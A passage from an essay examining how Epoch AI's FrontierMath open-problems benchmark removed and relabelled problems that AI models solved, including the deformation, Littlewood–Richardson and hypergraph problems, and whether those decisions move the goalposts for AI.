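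Gergely Bérczi, who contributed the problem, had already proved with J. Svendsen that such families exist for a very broad class of algebras. Their proof doesn't produce any, and Bérczi expected that an explicit solution for one spider would point towards a general strategy. GPT-5.2 Pro, running in software that David Turturean had built, then found a solution. Epoch AI noticed the flaw in the problem only afterwards. Epoch AI's *Explicit Deformations of Algebras* explains that the general strategy would be publishable, but that there was no reason to expect one instance to reveal it.

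This case fits Epoch AI's January definition of verifier misspecification almost exactly, because the answer was correct but the broader conceptual achievement was missing. Epoch AI treated it as a mistake in choosing the problem and changed its selection process to catch similar cases. It might have kept the question by asking for an algorithm that handles any algebra in the class and testing it on a challenge set.

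The solution was also more general than a single instance suggests. Turturean picks three elements of the one-variable algebra,

x = t/(1 − t), y = t²/((1 − t)(1 − 2t)) and z = 2t³/((1 − t)(1 − 2t)(1 − 3t)),

and proves that 1 and their first seven powers form a complete set of building blocks. Nothing in that step depends on the number seven, so the same choice works for spiders with three legs of any equal length. It doesn't cover algebras in which products such as xy survive. Epoch AI itself called the result "a highly non-trivial worked family of examples".

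### A counterexample that may not fit

The September removal involved no solution. The problem was to find a counterexample to a conjecture by Ronald King, Christophe Tollu and Frédéric Toumazet about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients. A partition writes a whole number as a sum, as in 6 = 3 + 2 + 1, and its length is the number of parts. A Littlewood–Richardson coefficient is computed from three partitions and counts how often one basic kind of symmetry appears when two others combine. If you multiply every part of the three partitions by t, the coefficient becomes a polynomial in t. When the original coefficient is 2, for instance, the polynomial is always t + 1. The three conjectured that these polynomials never have negative coefficients.

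Epoch AI's original write-up, *Stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients*, argues that the conjecture has no intrinsic reason to be true. It attributes the lack of counterexamples mainly to the difficulty of computing beyond length six or so, and suggests searching up to length 20. But according to Epoch AI's *A Negative Coefficient in a Stretched Littlewood–Richardson Polynomial*, the prompt allowed only partitions of length at most 7 whose parts add up to at most 30, so a counterexample of length 12 would have disproved the conjecture but failed the benchmark.

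Fewer than two billion triples of partitions fit within the prompt's limits. A large enough search could therefore have shown that the benchmark's problem had no solution while leaving the conjecture open. Raising the limits would have removed this mismatch only if the verifier could compute the larger polynomials, and computing them is the difficulty that has held up mathematicians.

Epoch AI warned at launch that some objects might exist but be too large for a verifier to certify. It aimed for problems whose contributors thought they were at least 80 per cent likely to be solvable as stated, including within the size limits.

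### The hypergraph problem

The July removal of the hypergraph problem is harder to defend, because both the verifier and the solution were good.

A hypergraph is a set of points with edges, each containing any number of the points. Choose some of the edges and count the points that lie in exactly one of them. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one edge and no choice of edges gives a count above n. For example, take points 1, 2 and 3 with edges {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Either edge alone gives a count of two, and so do both together, because point 2 lies in both and isn't counted. So H(2) is at least 3.

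Will Brian and Paul Larson had published a recursive rule that gives a lower bound for every n. At n = 15 the bound is 43 points. They suspected the bound was too low, but could not improve it in 2019 or in several later attempts. The benchmark problem was to find an algorithm that beats the bound by a constant factor, with the improvement already in effect at n = 15. Unlike the deformation problem, this one had a separate challenge to find a single hypergraph with 66 points for n = 20, so nobody could mistake one good example for the general result.

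Before anyone solved the problem, Brian rated it for Epoch AI as moderately interesting. He estimated that 5 to 10 mathematicians had made serious attempts and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. Epoch AI gave the same number of attempts on its page for the M23 polynomial, which it rated as a major advance.

After Barreto and Price obtained GPT-5.4 Pro's solution in March, Brian called it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He had wondered whether the solution's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. He wrote that the solution removed an inefficiency in the earlier construction, and he planned to write it up for publication. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* noted that this matched his advance assessment that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialty journal.

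The solution also did more than the task required. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* proves the constant-factor improvement for every n from 15 upwards and a stronger lower bound for large n. Together with an upper bound that Brian and Larson had already proved, the stronger bound gives the exact rate at which H(n) grows. Accepting the solution was correct by any standard that Brian had set.

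On 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem, explaining that it did not meet the minimum notability for the benchmark, "regardless of the content of the AI solution". The page is still labelled "Solved (AI)".

Epoch AI did not say which requirement the problem failed, but it was too recent to meet the one on age. In July, Epoch AI described the lowest tier as problems posed at least ten years ago on which at least two independent teams had worked, and Brian and Larson's conjecture was seven years old. In January, Epoch AI had described the lowest tier as results of moderate interest within a subfield, and Brian still thought his problem belonged there.

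Brian wanted a better bound and got one, while Epoch AI wanted evidence that AI can solve problems many mathematicians care about. The verifier could test the first aim, but no change to its code would have let it test the second, because that depends on how people value the result.

The problem was still useful for comparing models, whatever its solution is worth to mathematicians. In Epoch AI's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 solved it in 5 of 12 combined attempts, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed in all 12 of theirs.

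### Who solved it?

Epoch AI also records who deserves credit for a solution, separately from whether the verifier accepts it. Until September it had only two labels. A problem counted as solved by AI if AI had produced the result completely autonomously, and as solved by humans otherwise.

On 11 August Epoch AI applied the second label to the M23 polynomial. It wanted the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, and relied heavily on the mathematicians' own accounts. One of them thought it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Another described some of the most important decisions as human mathematical judgements. Huang and colleagues report using three AI models to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies. They wrote the article themselves and verified the final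 results without AI.

The next day Epoch AI marked the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI. It called this provisional because later reports might show that people had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas. The announcement and *An explicit half-flip family of 32-modular Hadamard matrices* (2026) both credit three people and Claude. In the post that Nechita quotes, Alpöge described the work only as "weekend fun" with two colleagues and Claude. This is weak evidence of who had the ideas. The matrix doesn't settle the question either, since even a careful analysis of its signs has recovered only part of the method.

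On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It had seen several solutions by people who directed AI step by step and would probably not have succeeded without it. It relabelled several problems but did not name them in the log, so the last labels recorded there are "solved by humans" for M23 and a provisional "solved by AI" for the Hadamard matrix.

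M23 looks like a natural candidate for the new "human + AI" label, although using AI at many stages doesn't prove that the work would have failed without it. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who needs a simple split between humans and AI should count "human + AI" as AI. This would change the totals, because a collaboration that counted as a human success in August would count as an AI success in September.

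Collaborations between researchers and AI are becoming common. Egan and colleagues had Claude write their programs and construct new Hadamard matrices of orders 5,788 and 8,476, then checked every matrix with an exact calculation.

### Do the changes move the goalposts?

A critic could object that whenever AI solves a problem, somebody finds a reason to discount the solution. If people treat solving a problem as a sign that it was too easy, no AI system can ever do well.

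Epoch AI anticipated the complaint. In January it described the benchmark as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Preregistration means publishing the standards for judging a result before the result exists. Epoch AI also preregistered its five caveats.

This is a good reply in most of the cases above. The caveat about misspecification covers the deformation problem, and the caveat about collaboration covers M23. The warning about objects too large to check covers the Littlewood–Richardson problem, which no AI system had solved.

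The reply fails for the hypergraph problem because none of the five caveats covers a problem that turns out to be less notable than its contributor believed. Epoch AI credited the solution to AI, so collaboration was not the issue. It did not claim that the solution relied on an overlooked result or a huge search, and the verifier accepted exactly what Brian had asked for. The remaining caveat, sample bias, concerns the benchmark as a whole. Epoch AI instead revised its preregistered assessment of how interesting the problem was.

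Epoch AI can still argue that it applied a general rule. A conjecture from 2019 fails a ten-year requirement regardless of who solves it. The editorial board also reviewed submissions for notability before the July expansion to 50 problems. Not all the changes have counted against AI; the September label, for example, did not.

But problems get more scrutiny once a solution is accepted. Epoch AI says it noticed the flaw in the deformation problem only after AI had solved it. Only two problems in the log were removed for not being important enough, and AI had already solved both. Two cases can't establish a bias, but if equally minor problems remain unsolved on the list, the benchmark will understate what AI has achieved.

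The editorial board expected some revision. Thomas Bloom wrote for Epoch AI that he might have to revise how difficult he considered a problem if its solution was simpler than expected. Daniel Litt thought that many problems "can only really be evaluated in retrospect". These positions are reasonable for a mathematician reading a new proof, but they are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's July description of the benchmark as a "stable reference point", since four of its first 16 problems were no longer in it by the end of that month.

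Epoch AI could show both its original and its revised judgements. The current hypergraph page omits most of Brian's advance ratings, which an earlier version displayed in full. If Epoch AI restored them beside the July decision, readers could see that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a problem its contributor considered worth publishing, and that the problem later fell below the benchmark's minimum.
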